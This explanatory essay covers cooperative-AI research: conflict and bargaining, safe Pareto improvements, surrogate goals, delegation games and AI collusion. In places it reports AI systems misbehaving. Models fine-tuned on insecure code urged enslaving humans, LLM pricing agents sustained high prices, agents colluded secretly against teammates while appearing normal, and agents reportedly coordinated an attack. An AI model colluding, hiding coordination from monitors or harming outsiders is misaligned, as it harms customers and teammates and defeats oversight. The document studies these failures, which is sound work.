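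The Center on Long-Term Risk has since changed its emphasis. According to its *Research* page, the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, but it now has two current agendas. The first is on safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off. The second is on personas, the Center's term for groups of related character traits in language models.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on understanding how harmful traits arise and preventing them, more than on measuring them. The Center's research page describes one reason for concern. Researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, to write insecure code, and some then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to 50% of responses were misaligned, although the training had nothing to do with such topics. In its annual review,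 the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) also mentions unpublished research on whether training in zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

The persona agenda also covers AI systems that want to cause suffering outside any conflict. A sadistic AI could torture victims who could not fight back, and a standard that counted only fights and carried-out threats between agents might miss this. Conflict avoidance was therefore never a complete measure of what the Center cares about, even if conflict is the most likely route to the worst outcomes.

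### Surrender and extortion

An agent that always gives in never fights, so it would score as perfectly cooperative on a simple count of conflicts, even if its owner lost everything. Clifton's stricter definition of a peaceful bargaining strategy is a set of strategies, one for each player, that doesn't lead to destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that do. In the original land dispute, country 1 expects 40 from war, so giving up all the land fails this test.

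But the test protects each side only to the extent that the side could do well by fighting. Once country 1 has its new weapon, country 2 expects −10 from war, so it rationally prefers giving up everything peacefully to fighting. An evaluator who wants to protect weak parties has to add another standard, such as a fair bargaining solution.

Giving in may also attract threats. In Clifton's example, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2 if a threat is carried out. If the target can avoid this by giving up 4, a target that always gives in loses 4 each time. A target known never to give in gives a rational threatener no reason to make the threat, but it loses 10 if somebody carries out the threat anyway. Refusing leads to smaller losses on average if this happens in fewer than 40% of the cases in which a target that gives in would have lost 4. The target that gives in would still do better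 on a count of carried-out threats, since it never suffers one.

An evaluator needs to count conflicts across a whole population of agents, because one agent's response to a threat affects others. A target that gives in makes threatening more profitable, and the threatener may next approach someone who refuses. An agent that deters threats could therefore reduce the total number of conflicts even if it occasionally fights.

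Firmness is hard to score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists punitiveness among the tendencies that can help cooperation or fuel conflict, depending on context. Taylor uses the word for punishment out of proportion to the wrong, as distinct from useful deterrence. Defecting once after a partner defects may keep cooperation going, while defecting forever after one mistake destroys it. Taylor treats it as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive, so developers can't assume they can train firmness without punitiveness.

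### Isn't this just expected welfare?

A utilitarian could say that catastrophic conflict doesn't need a separate criterion. If evaluators assign it an accurate payoff, it will lower the average payoff by the right amount, and they can keep choosing the agents with the highest average.

The Center expects deliberate harm by AI systems to be among the largest s-risks "in expectation", so it too multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. It claims that catastrophic conflict makes up a large part of the expected harm. Someone could accept this and still use expected welfare as the final standard.

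Avoiding conflict is hard to defend as an absolute rule. It would rank a pair of agents that always gains 1 point above a pair that gains 99 but has a small fight once in a billion encounters. It would also give a perfect score to agents that refused to deal with anyone.

The rule makes more sense as a guard against mistakes in estimating the average. An evaluator who watched a pair of agents for 1,700 encounters without a fight could be about 95% confident that the pair fought less than once in 570 encounters. The second pair from the start of this section does fight less often than that, but it would have only an 18% chance of getting through 1,700 encounters without a fight. Rarer and larger disasters would be even harder to rule out by testing, and agents might behave differently when the stakes were real. An evaluator could therefore reasonably reject agents that make huge threats, even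 if their average score in tests was excellent.

Choosing the right value for the fight also requires an ethical judgment, which better measurement can't settle. Somebody who gives more weight to suffering might value the fight at −50,000 instead of −5,000, which would lower the second pair's average from 93.9 to 48.9.

### Doubts about the premises

A commentary written for the Alignment Newsletter and posted below the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface agrees that the agenda makes sense for people who consider preventing vast suffering far more important than preventing extinction. For others, it argues that different technical work would probably do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seems to be both a more likely danger and an easier one to address.

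The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that conflict could also destroy civilisation, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. So even someone who gives suffering no special weight has a reason to prevent conflict. But the Center concedes that its work is more clearly important for people who focus on the worst outcomes. Its reply supports treating catastrophic conflict as one serious risk among several. Putting it first requires either the further moral premise that suffering deserves special weight or strong evidence about how likely such conflict is.

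Another comment below the preface challenges the claim that conflict is a main route to vast suffering. Even without any fighting, an intergalactic civilisation that used 0.01% of its resources for realistic simulations containing suffering could create more suffering than there has been in all of Earth's history. Under the Center's later definition, though, whether this would be an s-risk depends on how much suffering we should expect anyway.

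Many people also doubt that highly intelligent AI systems would fight, since they should be good at finding better alternatives. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the ability to cooperate is useful for almost any goal, but argues that intelligence alone may not be enough to avoid conflict. An agent may have too little evidence to work out what a secretive opponent wants, and two intelligent agents can still make incompatible commitments. The Center's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* grants that AI systems could avoid some conflicts if they could share private information and bind themselves to agreements. But early competition might make it risky to adopt the technology this requires, and neither ability would stop an agent that wanted to do harm.

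A related suggestion is to leave the problem to future AI assistants, which would be better at solving it. The Center replies that developers may fail to align those assistants, or may build highly capable systems without them. Even aligned systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, and might have little time to learn how. These are good reasons to do some work in advance, but weaker reasons to prefer it to alignment research, because the assistants would be useful only if alignment succeeded.

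### Other ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues start from a broader list of failures, sorted by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What we want from them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Incompatible strategies, too few chances to interact |
| Conflict | Different | Cooperation | Social dilemmas, military uses, extortion |
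| Collusion | Competing | Competition | Price-fixing in markets, hidden messages |

By this definition, the friends who go to different concerts are in conflict, although neither has harmed the other. It covers small failures to cooperate as well as the catastrophes the Center wants to prevent.

Miscoordination can also cause a catastrophe. Two AI systems that run a power grid for the same owner might respond to a fault in incompatible ways and cause a blackout. Their interests don't conflict and neither makes threats, but a loss of 5,000 points is just as bad when a misunderstanding causes it. Someone who chose the conflict standard because of the size of the losses would have to count this failure too. In collusion, by contrast, the agents reach a peaceful agreement, but it harms people outside it.

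With the broader list, some researchers would work on different problems, such as how errors spread through large networks of agents, but much of the work would stay the same. Hammond and colleagues name seven factors that can lead to these failures, and two of them, information asymmetries and difficulties with commitment and trust, closely match the mechanisms that Fearon used to explain war.

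## Can conflict be made less costly without agreeing on what is fair?

Two parties that can't agree on how to divide something may still agree on a less harmful way to settle the dispute. In Powell's example, two countries let a simulation decide the outcome of their war instead of fighting it, and neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair border. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever strategies they would have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who each have a representative bargain for them.

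This standard is for evaluating changes rather than outcomes. We can use it to check whether a new way of choosing between Bach and Stravinsky is better for both friends than the old one, but not whether Bach is better than Stravinsky. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who must decide which of two games Alice and Bob will play. If one game is a safe Pareto improvement on the other, the outsider can choose it without predicting which equilibrium Alice and Bob would reach in either game.

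### Simulating the war

Suppose two AIs want to divide a resource worth 100 to each of them, and each can demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 40, the remaining 20 is wasted. If both demand 60, they fight. They are equally strong and the winner takes everything, but both lose 40 in value by fighting, so each expects 50 − 40 = 10.

In its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AIs could end up making incompatible demands. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% before it can check what the other has done. An AI could instead promise to back down if the demands clash, but its opponent could then demand 60% without risk.

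Simulated conflict changes only what happens after a clash:

1. Each AI sets its demand as it would have done anyway.
2. If the demands are compatible, each AI gets what it demanded.
3. If they clash and both AIs have committed to the scheme, they simulate the war, and the simulated winner takes the 100.
4. If they clash and either AI hasn't committed to it, they fight as before.

Each AI now expects 50 from a clash instead of 10. If one were strong enough to win 70% of the time, it would expect 70 instead of 30, and the other would expect 30 instead of −10. The weaker AI might think this division unfair, but it still prefers it to the real war. Each AI only has to compare its own payoffs with and without the scheme, so nobody has to compare one AI's gains with the other's.

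The AIs don't even have to agree on what would happen without simulated conflict, because it is at least as good for both of them after every combination of demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that such agreement can be hard to reach. In Chicken, for example, each driver has a reason to claim that it expects the other to swerve, whatever it really expects.

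A safe Pareto improvement can still leave a terrible outcome. In one of the Center's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence over them. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if their demands clash, both will try to seize power, but the device won't be used. This is better for both of them, but it is neither fair nor peaceful.

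### Why a cheaper war can raise demands

The scheme works as described only if the AIs don't change their demands because of it. An AI that demands 40 is sure to get 40. If it demands 60, its expected payoff depends on the probability *q* that the other AI yields. When a clash leads to a real war, the expected payoff is 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is at least 40 only if *q* is at least 60%. When a clash leads to a simulated war, the expected payoff is 60*q* + 50(1 − *q*), which is at least 50 whatever *q* is, so demanding 60 is always better than demanding 40.

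This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone has reduced the harm from failure. Suppose AI 1 would have demanded only 40 because it feared war, leaving AI 2 with 60. Once AI 1 can rely on a simulation, it demands 60, and AI 2's expected payoff falls to 50. Both are better off than if they had made those demands and fought, but AI 2 is worse off than if nobody had proposed the scheme, so it would do better to refuse the scheme.

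Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach suggests a way to prevent this. In their model, people who send representatives can restrict what the representatives may do and change how they score the outcomes. For example, an AI's owner could forbid it to wage a real war and tell it to score a simulated war at 10, the same as a real one.

| Demands | Owners' payoffs with real war | Representatives' scores | Owners' payoffs with simulated war |
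|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain the same way, and the owners gain whenever the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't need to assign probabilities to how the representatives will play, but they do have to assume that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for a program that responds only to its payoffs, but less so for a language model, which might detect that the war is simulated and bargain differently.

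### Surrogate goals

The same principle can make threats less harmful. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests giving an AI an extra goal that its owner considers meaningless, so that opponents threaten this goal instead of what the owner cares about.

In Clifton's example of a threat, carrying it out costs the target 10 and the threatener 2, while giving in costs the target 4. Suppose the target's owner builds an AI that also wants to preserve a worthless file. The surrogate goal then works as follows:

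1. Before anyone makes a threat, the owner makes the AI as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to an equally credible threat of real harm.
2. The threatener finds that destroying the file would cost it slightly less than doing real harm, say 1.9 instead of 2, so it threatens the file.
3. If the AI gives in, the owner loses 4, as before.
4. If the AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the file is gone. The owner loses nothing it valued, and the threatener loses 1.9.

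The threatener has to lose almost as much by destroying the file as by doing real harm. Suppose it always carries out its threat when refused and gains 4 when the target gives in. If it loses 2 by doing real harm, that threat is worth making only if the target gives in more than a third of the time. If it loses 1.9 by destroying the file, the threshold is about 32%, so it has little extra reason to make threats. If it lost nothing by destroying the file, the threat would be worth making whenever there was any chance that the AI would give in. If it lost more than 2, it would go back to threatening real harm.

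The owner may not know these costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models threateners who know better than the target how a threat would affect their own reputation or how third parties would react. If the owner makes the surrogate goal attractive enough to draw every threat, threatening will become more profitable for some opponents, but if the owner tries to leave threateners no better off than before, the surrogate goal will fail to deflect some of them.

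The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with another objection, that a strategy can beat the default without being the best one available. An owner might do even better with an AI that ignores all threats. A surrogate goal is therefore easiest to defend when the owner has already decided how firm the AI should be and wants to limit the damage if a threat is carried out anyway.

### Two tests for inflated demands

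An owner who expects only simulated wars or threats to worthless files may still build a more aggressive AI, so other parties will want evidence that taking part won't expose them to higher demands. The Center proposes two conditions that could reassure them.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Joining the scheme therefore does not weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. Foreknowledge independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part.

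An agent can satisfy participation independence without foreknowledge independence. Suppose an AI has to make the same demand of everyone it meets, and 30% of its counterparts would yield to a demand of 60. If it knew in advance that a counterpart would not take part in simulated conflict, it would demand 40, because it would expect only 25 from demanding 60. It expects 53 from demanding 60 of a participant. If it thinks that 90% of counterparts will take part, it expects an average of 50.2 from demanding 60, so it demands 60 from everybody, including those who will not take part.

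Joining the scheme doesn't change what this AI demands of a particular counterpart, so the AI satisfies participation independence. But it demands more than it would have if it had known that the counterpart would not join. This harms those who stay out of the scheme, because 70% of them now end up in a real war with an AI that would otherwise have settled for 40. Foreknowledge independence rules this out, which is a good reason to require it when many agents can't or won't take part.

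The Center considers it an open question which condition counterparts would insist on, and says that the argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear. Foreknowledge independence is also harder to test, because an evaluator must change what the AI, or the developer who trained it to be tough, expected beforehand. To test participation independence, an evaluator only has to switch the counterpart's participation on and off and compare the AI's demands.

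The order in which a developer makes decisions may therefore matter. An AI that receives its surrogate goal before deciding how much to demand has something to lose from provoking threats. But if the developer sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will target a worthless file, nobody involved in that decision has a reason to be careful about provoking them.

### Which improvement?

Agents that all want a safe Pareto improvement may still want different ones. After a clash, AI 1 might propose dividing the resource 70–30 and AI 2 might propose 30–70. Both prefer either division to a war that leaves them with 10, but if each accepts only its own proposal, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. The agents now disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this disagreement can lead to the same harm the improvement was supposed to prevent.

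*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program announces a set of better outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's code. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise the programs keep to their defaults.

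In the concert game, suppose agent 1 insists on Bach and agent 2 insists on Stravinsky, so both would get 0. The worst efficient outcome for agent 1 is Stravinsky, which gives it 2, and the worst for agent 2 is Bach, which gives it 1. Agent 1 can safely offer to accept any outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and itself at least 2. Agent 2 would get 1 by going to Bach anyway, so the offer doesn't reward it for holding out. Agent 2 can likewise offer to accept any outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 2 and itself at least 1. Only (2, 1) satisfies both offers. The agents can get these payoffs on average by rolling a shared die that sends them to Bach, to Stravinsky or to different concerts with equal probability.

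DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well if it adds such offers to its program. If agents make the offers whenever they lose nothing by doing so, each gets at least as much as it would from its worst efficient outcome, which amounts to conceding completely. They also show that agents may do no better than this, so some waste can remain, such as deliberately missing a third of all concerts.

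The guarantee protects against catastrophic wars, but not necessarily against ordinary costly ones. When two AIs can divide 100 in any way they like, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing. A war that costs each AI 40 and leaves each with 10 is better than that, so the guarantee doesn't help them. If fighting cost each AI 1,000 instead, war would leave each at −950, and the guarantee would bring both up to at least 0.

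It also rests on assumptions that real AI systems may not meet:

- **The agents commit simultaneously.** An agent that moves first might influence what the other does. The Center reports unpublished work in which the main argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but it hasn't checked this precisely.
- **The agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.** This includes counterparts that don't take part themselves. If an agent makes its offer only to those that don't bargain harder in response, bargaining harder forfeits the offer. But a counterpart might react to a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses these methods at all. The Center also notes that the published program makes its offer too freely, which invites exploitation, and that the apparent remedy needs checking.
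- **Each agent can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances.** Otherwise it can't tell whether the other raised its demands because of the scheme. Surrogate goals might avoid this problem if a counterpart only has to check that the AI has the new goal and full control over the bargaining.

Disagreement over which improvement to use may be common when agents can pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine options per player. Changing the representatives' options and scores, as Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, could produce a safe Pareto improvement in 6.4% of the games. The share rose to 46% with a more flexible method, in which the players first play a symbolic game and then act and pay each other according to its result.

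However, in most of the games where the flexible method worked, only one player could gain, while the other was no worse off. In the games where both could gain, they preferred different improvements 63% of the time, compared with about 3% under the original method. This suggests that the methods that create the most opportunities for improvement also leave more disagreement over which improvement to choose. Real disputes aren't random tables of numbers, though, so these figures don't show how often the methods would prevent a war.

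### Is it worth working on this now?

The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that safe Pareto improvements will "likely be used by default", since AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe should see their advantages. It still argues for early work because people or early AIs might rule these improvements out by mistake. An AI might make a crude commitment that it can't later revise, or bargain in a way that gives others no reason to take part.

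The Center's agenda has three parts. First, it plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether information about safe Pareto improvements helps. Second, it plans to study when agents would choose these improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this takes little effort. Third, it wants to prepare research that AI assistants could take over, although it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

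One of the Center's examples shows that even minor precautions can be difficult. If a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, the surviving AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a developer could reasonably refuse to give it that discretion while the supporting theory still has gaps.

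Early work can achieve less if AIs would use safe Pareto improvements by default. Suppose they would do so in 90% of the disputes where these improvements could prevent a disaster, and early work made the improvements available in a fifth of the rest. Early work would then change the result in 2% of those disputes. That could justify a small research programme if the disasters were large enough, but not expensive changes to how companies train their models, which the Center isn't asking for at this stage.

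Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A company would need to know whether this is true before giving its agents the power to make binding commitments, so this question can't wait for better AI assistants, though much of the theory probably can. Until researchers settle it, the company can at least avoid commitments that its agents could never revise.

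## Whose welfare counts when AI agents act for others?

An AI can be given a surrogate goal, such as protecting a worthless file. If a threatener destroys the file, the AI's payoff falls but its owner loses nothing, so an evaluator has to decide whose payoff to record. This question did not arise in the concert game because the friends chose for themselves.

When AI agents act for others, an evaluator could count the goals or welfare of up to four groups. The agents have goals or reward functions. The principals they act for have preferences that the agents may not share. Outsiders, such as customers or neighbours, are affected but have no agent in the interaction. AI systems may also have interests of their own, which needn't match what their reward functions score.

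Dafoe and colleagues describe two perspectives that lead researchers to count different people's welfare. From the individual perspective, a researcher helps one party reach its goals when other parties are also acting, usually by improving its skills. From the planner perspective, the researcher tries to raise some measure of a population's social welfare, usually by changing its rules or institutions. A company that buys a negotiating agent takes the individual perspective, and a regulator who oversees the market takes the planner perspective.

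Dafoe and colleagues also separate vertical problems, where an agent may not do what its principal wants, from horizontal ones, where several principals need to reach a good result together. They leave most vertical problems to research on AI alignment. Sourbut and colleagues study both kinds at once in what they call delegation games.

### Two cars and two passengers

In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own payoffs, and the first passenger would rather see the sea.

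| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. Their passengers then average 2.5 when they could have averaged 5. Sourbut and colleagues call this gap the principals' welfare regret.

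Better cooperation between the cars may not help their passengers much. The cars can reach their largest total, 8, in two ways, and their own payoffs give them no reason to prefer either. But one gives the passengers a total of 10 and the other gives them 6. If the cars choose at random and their total averages 7, the passengers' total can average as little as 5.5 or as much as 9.1.

The passengers would probably do well if they chose for themselves, since the first never does worse by taking the beachfront and the second never does worse by taking the motorway. The main problem is that the first car's objective favours the wrong road.

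### Four sources of loss

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures to explain how principals lose welfare. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it shows | Value when both cars take the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | 0.33 for car 1, 0.83 for car 2 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply to the others | 1 for both |
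| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match their combined payoff | 0.33 |
| Collective capability | How far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their largest total | 0 |

The alignment figures depend on how the analyst rescales the payoffs before comparing them. The figures above come from a simple method based on each party's largest deviation from a midpoint. The method Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, which uses every outcome, gives 0.24 and 0.90 for the cars' individual alignment.

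Principals can end up badly off even when each has perfect control of their agent. Suppose two people face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01. A lone defector gets 1 and the other person gets 0. Each person has an agent that shares their preferences exactly and always plays its best response. Both agents defect, so each person gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of possible welfare.

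Agents with very similar preferences can fail just as badly. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both get the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both would do well if they named high numbers, but each can gain by naming a number slightly lower than the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

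Even agents with perfect scores for control and cooperation may not maximise the principals' total. Suppose the two friends send agents to settle the concert game. Tripling agent 2's rewards doesn't change its preferences, but it again moves the agents' largest total from Bach to Stravinsky, so the friends get 4 between them instead of 5. Sourbut and colleagues show that agents with perfect scores guarantee their principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, unless the agents' payoffs have the same relative scales as the principals'.

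### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues sets an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret:

regret ≤ (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r* × [(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*

The first term covers misalignment between principals and their agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, *m*ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on the rescaling method.

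The square brackets contain the agents' own loss of welfare. Their average payoff is *w*₀ in their worst equilibrium, and *w*ₑ if they also make mistakes of the size that their individual capabilities allow. The highest average they could reach is *w*\*, and CC is their collective capability. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'.

The remainder, *R*, covers differences in scale like the tripled rewards. It is zero if the same conversion factor applies to every agent and principal. It can also be made zero by a suitable choice of *r* if all the agents have the same preferences.

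For the two cars on the motorway, misalignment contributes 2.33 to the limit and the other terms add 1.33, for a total of 3.67. The passengers' actual regret is 2.5. The limit guarantees nothing here, because even the worst outcome in the table has a regret of only 3.5. The theorem is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how much the principals will lose.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 random games at each step, with about ten outcomes per game. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. They found the same general pattern in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the limit became less informative as the games grew.

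They then tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of each size. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer needs to watch the agents act both alone and together, and to know what they could have got by acting differently, which the observer may never see. A company that sees two deployed agents reach a poor deal may therefore be able to tell whether they had the right goals, but not whether they bargained badly.

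These results use the principals' average payoff as the welfare function, though Sourbut and colleagues say that their concepts don't depend heavily on this choice. Like the sum, the average requires comparable units. It also counts only the principals. The passengers' table, for example, leaves out the effect of traffic on people who live beside the beachfront road.

### When cooperation harms customers

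Leaving people out matters most when the agents gain at those people's expense. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price in pounds is 10 minus the total number of units they sell. If each chooses the quantity that maximises its own profit given the other's quantity, each sells 3.33 units. If they collude to maximise their joint profit, each sells 2.5.

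| | Sellers compete | Sellers collude |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £3.33 | £5 |
| Units sold | 6.67 | 5 |
| Sellers' joint profit | £22.2 | £25 |
| Buyers' gain | £22.2 | £12.5 |
| Total | £44.4 | £37.5 |

The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay. Collusion earns the sellers another £2.8 and costs the buyers £9.7. The buyers lose partly because they pay more for the units they still buy, and partly because they no longer buy units that were worth more to them than the competitive price.

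The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns £12.5 if both cut back to 2.5 units, and £11.1 if both keep selling 3.33. If only one cuts back, it earns £10.4 and the other earns £13.9. An agent that has learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore has the skill that a cartel needs. If an evaluator counts only the sellers, the sum, the product and the smallest payoff are all highest under collusion, which is also a Pareto improvement on competition.

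Once the buyers are included, the sum favours competition instead of collusion, provided that a pound matters equally to everyone. But neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the buyers are worse off if the sellers collude and the sellers are worse off if they compete. If we compare the outcomes by their smallest payoff and treat the buyers as one party, collusion is better, since all three parties get £12.5, whereas each seller gets only £11.1 under competition. If we count 100 similar buyers separately, each gets 22p under competition and about 13p under collusion, so the same rule favours competition. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count outsiders as a group or as individuals, as well as whether to count them at all.

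Dafoe and colleagues list other cases in which people cooperate at the expense of others, such as criminals who trade on hidden websites and students who share answers in an exam. They still hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They expect the direct benefit to those who cooperate to outweigh the harm to others in most cases. They also expect many improvements in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train may stay evenly matched.

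The cartel is an exception, since the harm is more than three times the direct benefit. Giving the buyers better agents could help if those agents bargained as a group. But each of the 100 buyers loses only about 10p to the cartel, while each seller gains £1.39, so the sellers have a much stronger reason to organise.

### Do AI sellers keep prices high?

Pricing programs may charge cartel prices without any agreement. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, cited in *Institutional AI* (2026), programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), such programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can follow instructions in many settings without this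 training, so they are more plausible as real pricing agents.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Sellers in such a market can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to their costs, and most standard learning programs do. Bichler and colleagues ran seven of these programs against each other and against copies of themselves for 10 million periods. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB, 20 ended near this competitive price.

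Language models priced differently depending on how a seller set them up. In one setup, the model named a price every period after reading a full record that included its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices above the competitive level. In another setup, the model saw a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 periods, and prices fell close to the lowest available.

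Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time to see what affected prices. Asking the model for a set of probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, lowered them the most. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

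The models' written notes fit this explanation. Agents with the full record mentioned concerns such as avoiding price wars in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% for agents with summaries. They sometimes decided against a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to lower its prices in response. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reveal how a model reached its decision.

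*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use near-identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and information. These differences don't always restore competition. Bichler and colleagues describe one agent that set a high price and a rival that learned to sell profitably below it without seeing that price. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win customers back, and both could keep charging more than their costs. But the high price collapsed after about 200 periods against a program that could use the language model's prices to calculate its own best response.

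Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. Whether sellers legally colluded matters for deciding whom to punish, but it matters less for measuring welfare, because buyers pay the same high price whether the sellers agreed on it or learned it separately.

Buyers' own agents may not protect them either. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of language models that shop for consumers.

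### Collusion inside a team

Agents can also collude against their teammates. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language models shared tasks, such as scheduling meetings, allocating software work and transferring hospital patients. The teams were supposed to maximise the sum of their members' rewards. *Colosseum* defines collusion as coordination among some agents that steers the result away from this goal.

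They opened a private channel between two members of each team and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. One measure was whether the pair came closer than its teammates to the rewards it could have had. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models tested gave each result.

| Change after adding the private channel | Pair given ordinary instructions | Pair told to maximise its own joint reward |
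|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage over teammates rose | 11 | 15 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even without instructions to do so, but 11 of 19 models is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference, and the pair's advantage was as likely to rise as to fall, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would show one only 1% of the time, so the effect of telling agents to favour themselves is much clearer.

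Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. One of their examples of unprompted collusion would be ordinary teamwork on a public channel. In it, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner pick a different one to avoid duplicating work.

Reading agents' messages isn't enough to detect collusion. Some agents planned to collude but often acted normally, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. In the hospital task, colluding groups reached their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared resources. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information both reduced collusion significantly.

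METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a real case in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated in an attack on a company outside the system.

### Where to draw the boundary

The agents' own payoffs are the easiest to measure, because a developer can often read them from the reward functions. But they may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Sourbut and colleagues use the agents' total payoff to measure how well they cooperate, and point out that an artificial agent may have no wellbeing. They suggest that if agents do have interests that matter for their own sake, analysts may want to consider the agents' true wellbeing as well.

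Reward points and scores like GTAlign's "LLM welfare" would be poor evidence of that wellbeing. Counting every copy of an AI equally would also favour whichever company ran the most copies. Until researchers have better evidence, evaluators should keep AI systems' possible welfare separate from the systems' reward scores, and shouldn't add those scores to people's payoffs.

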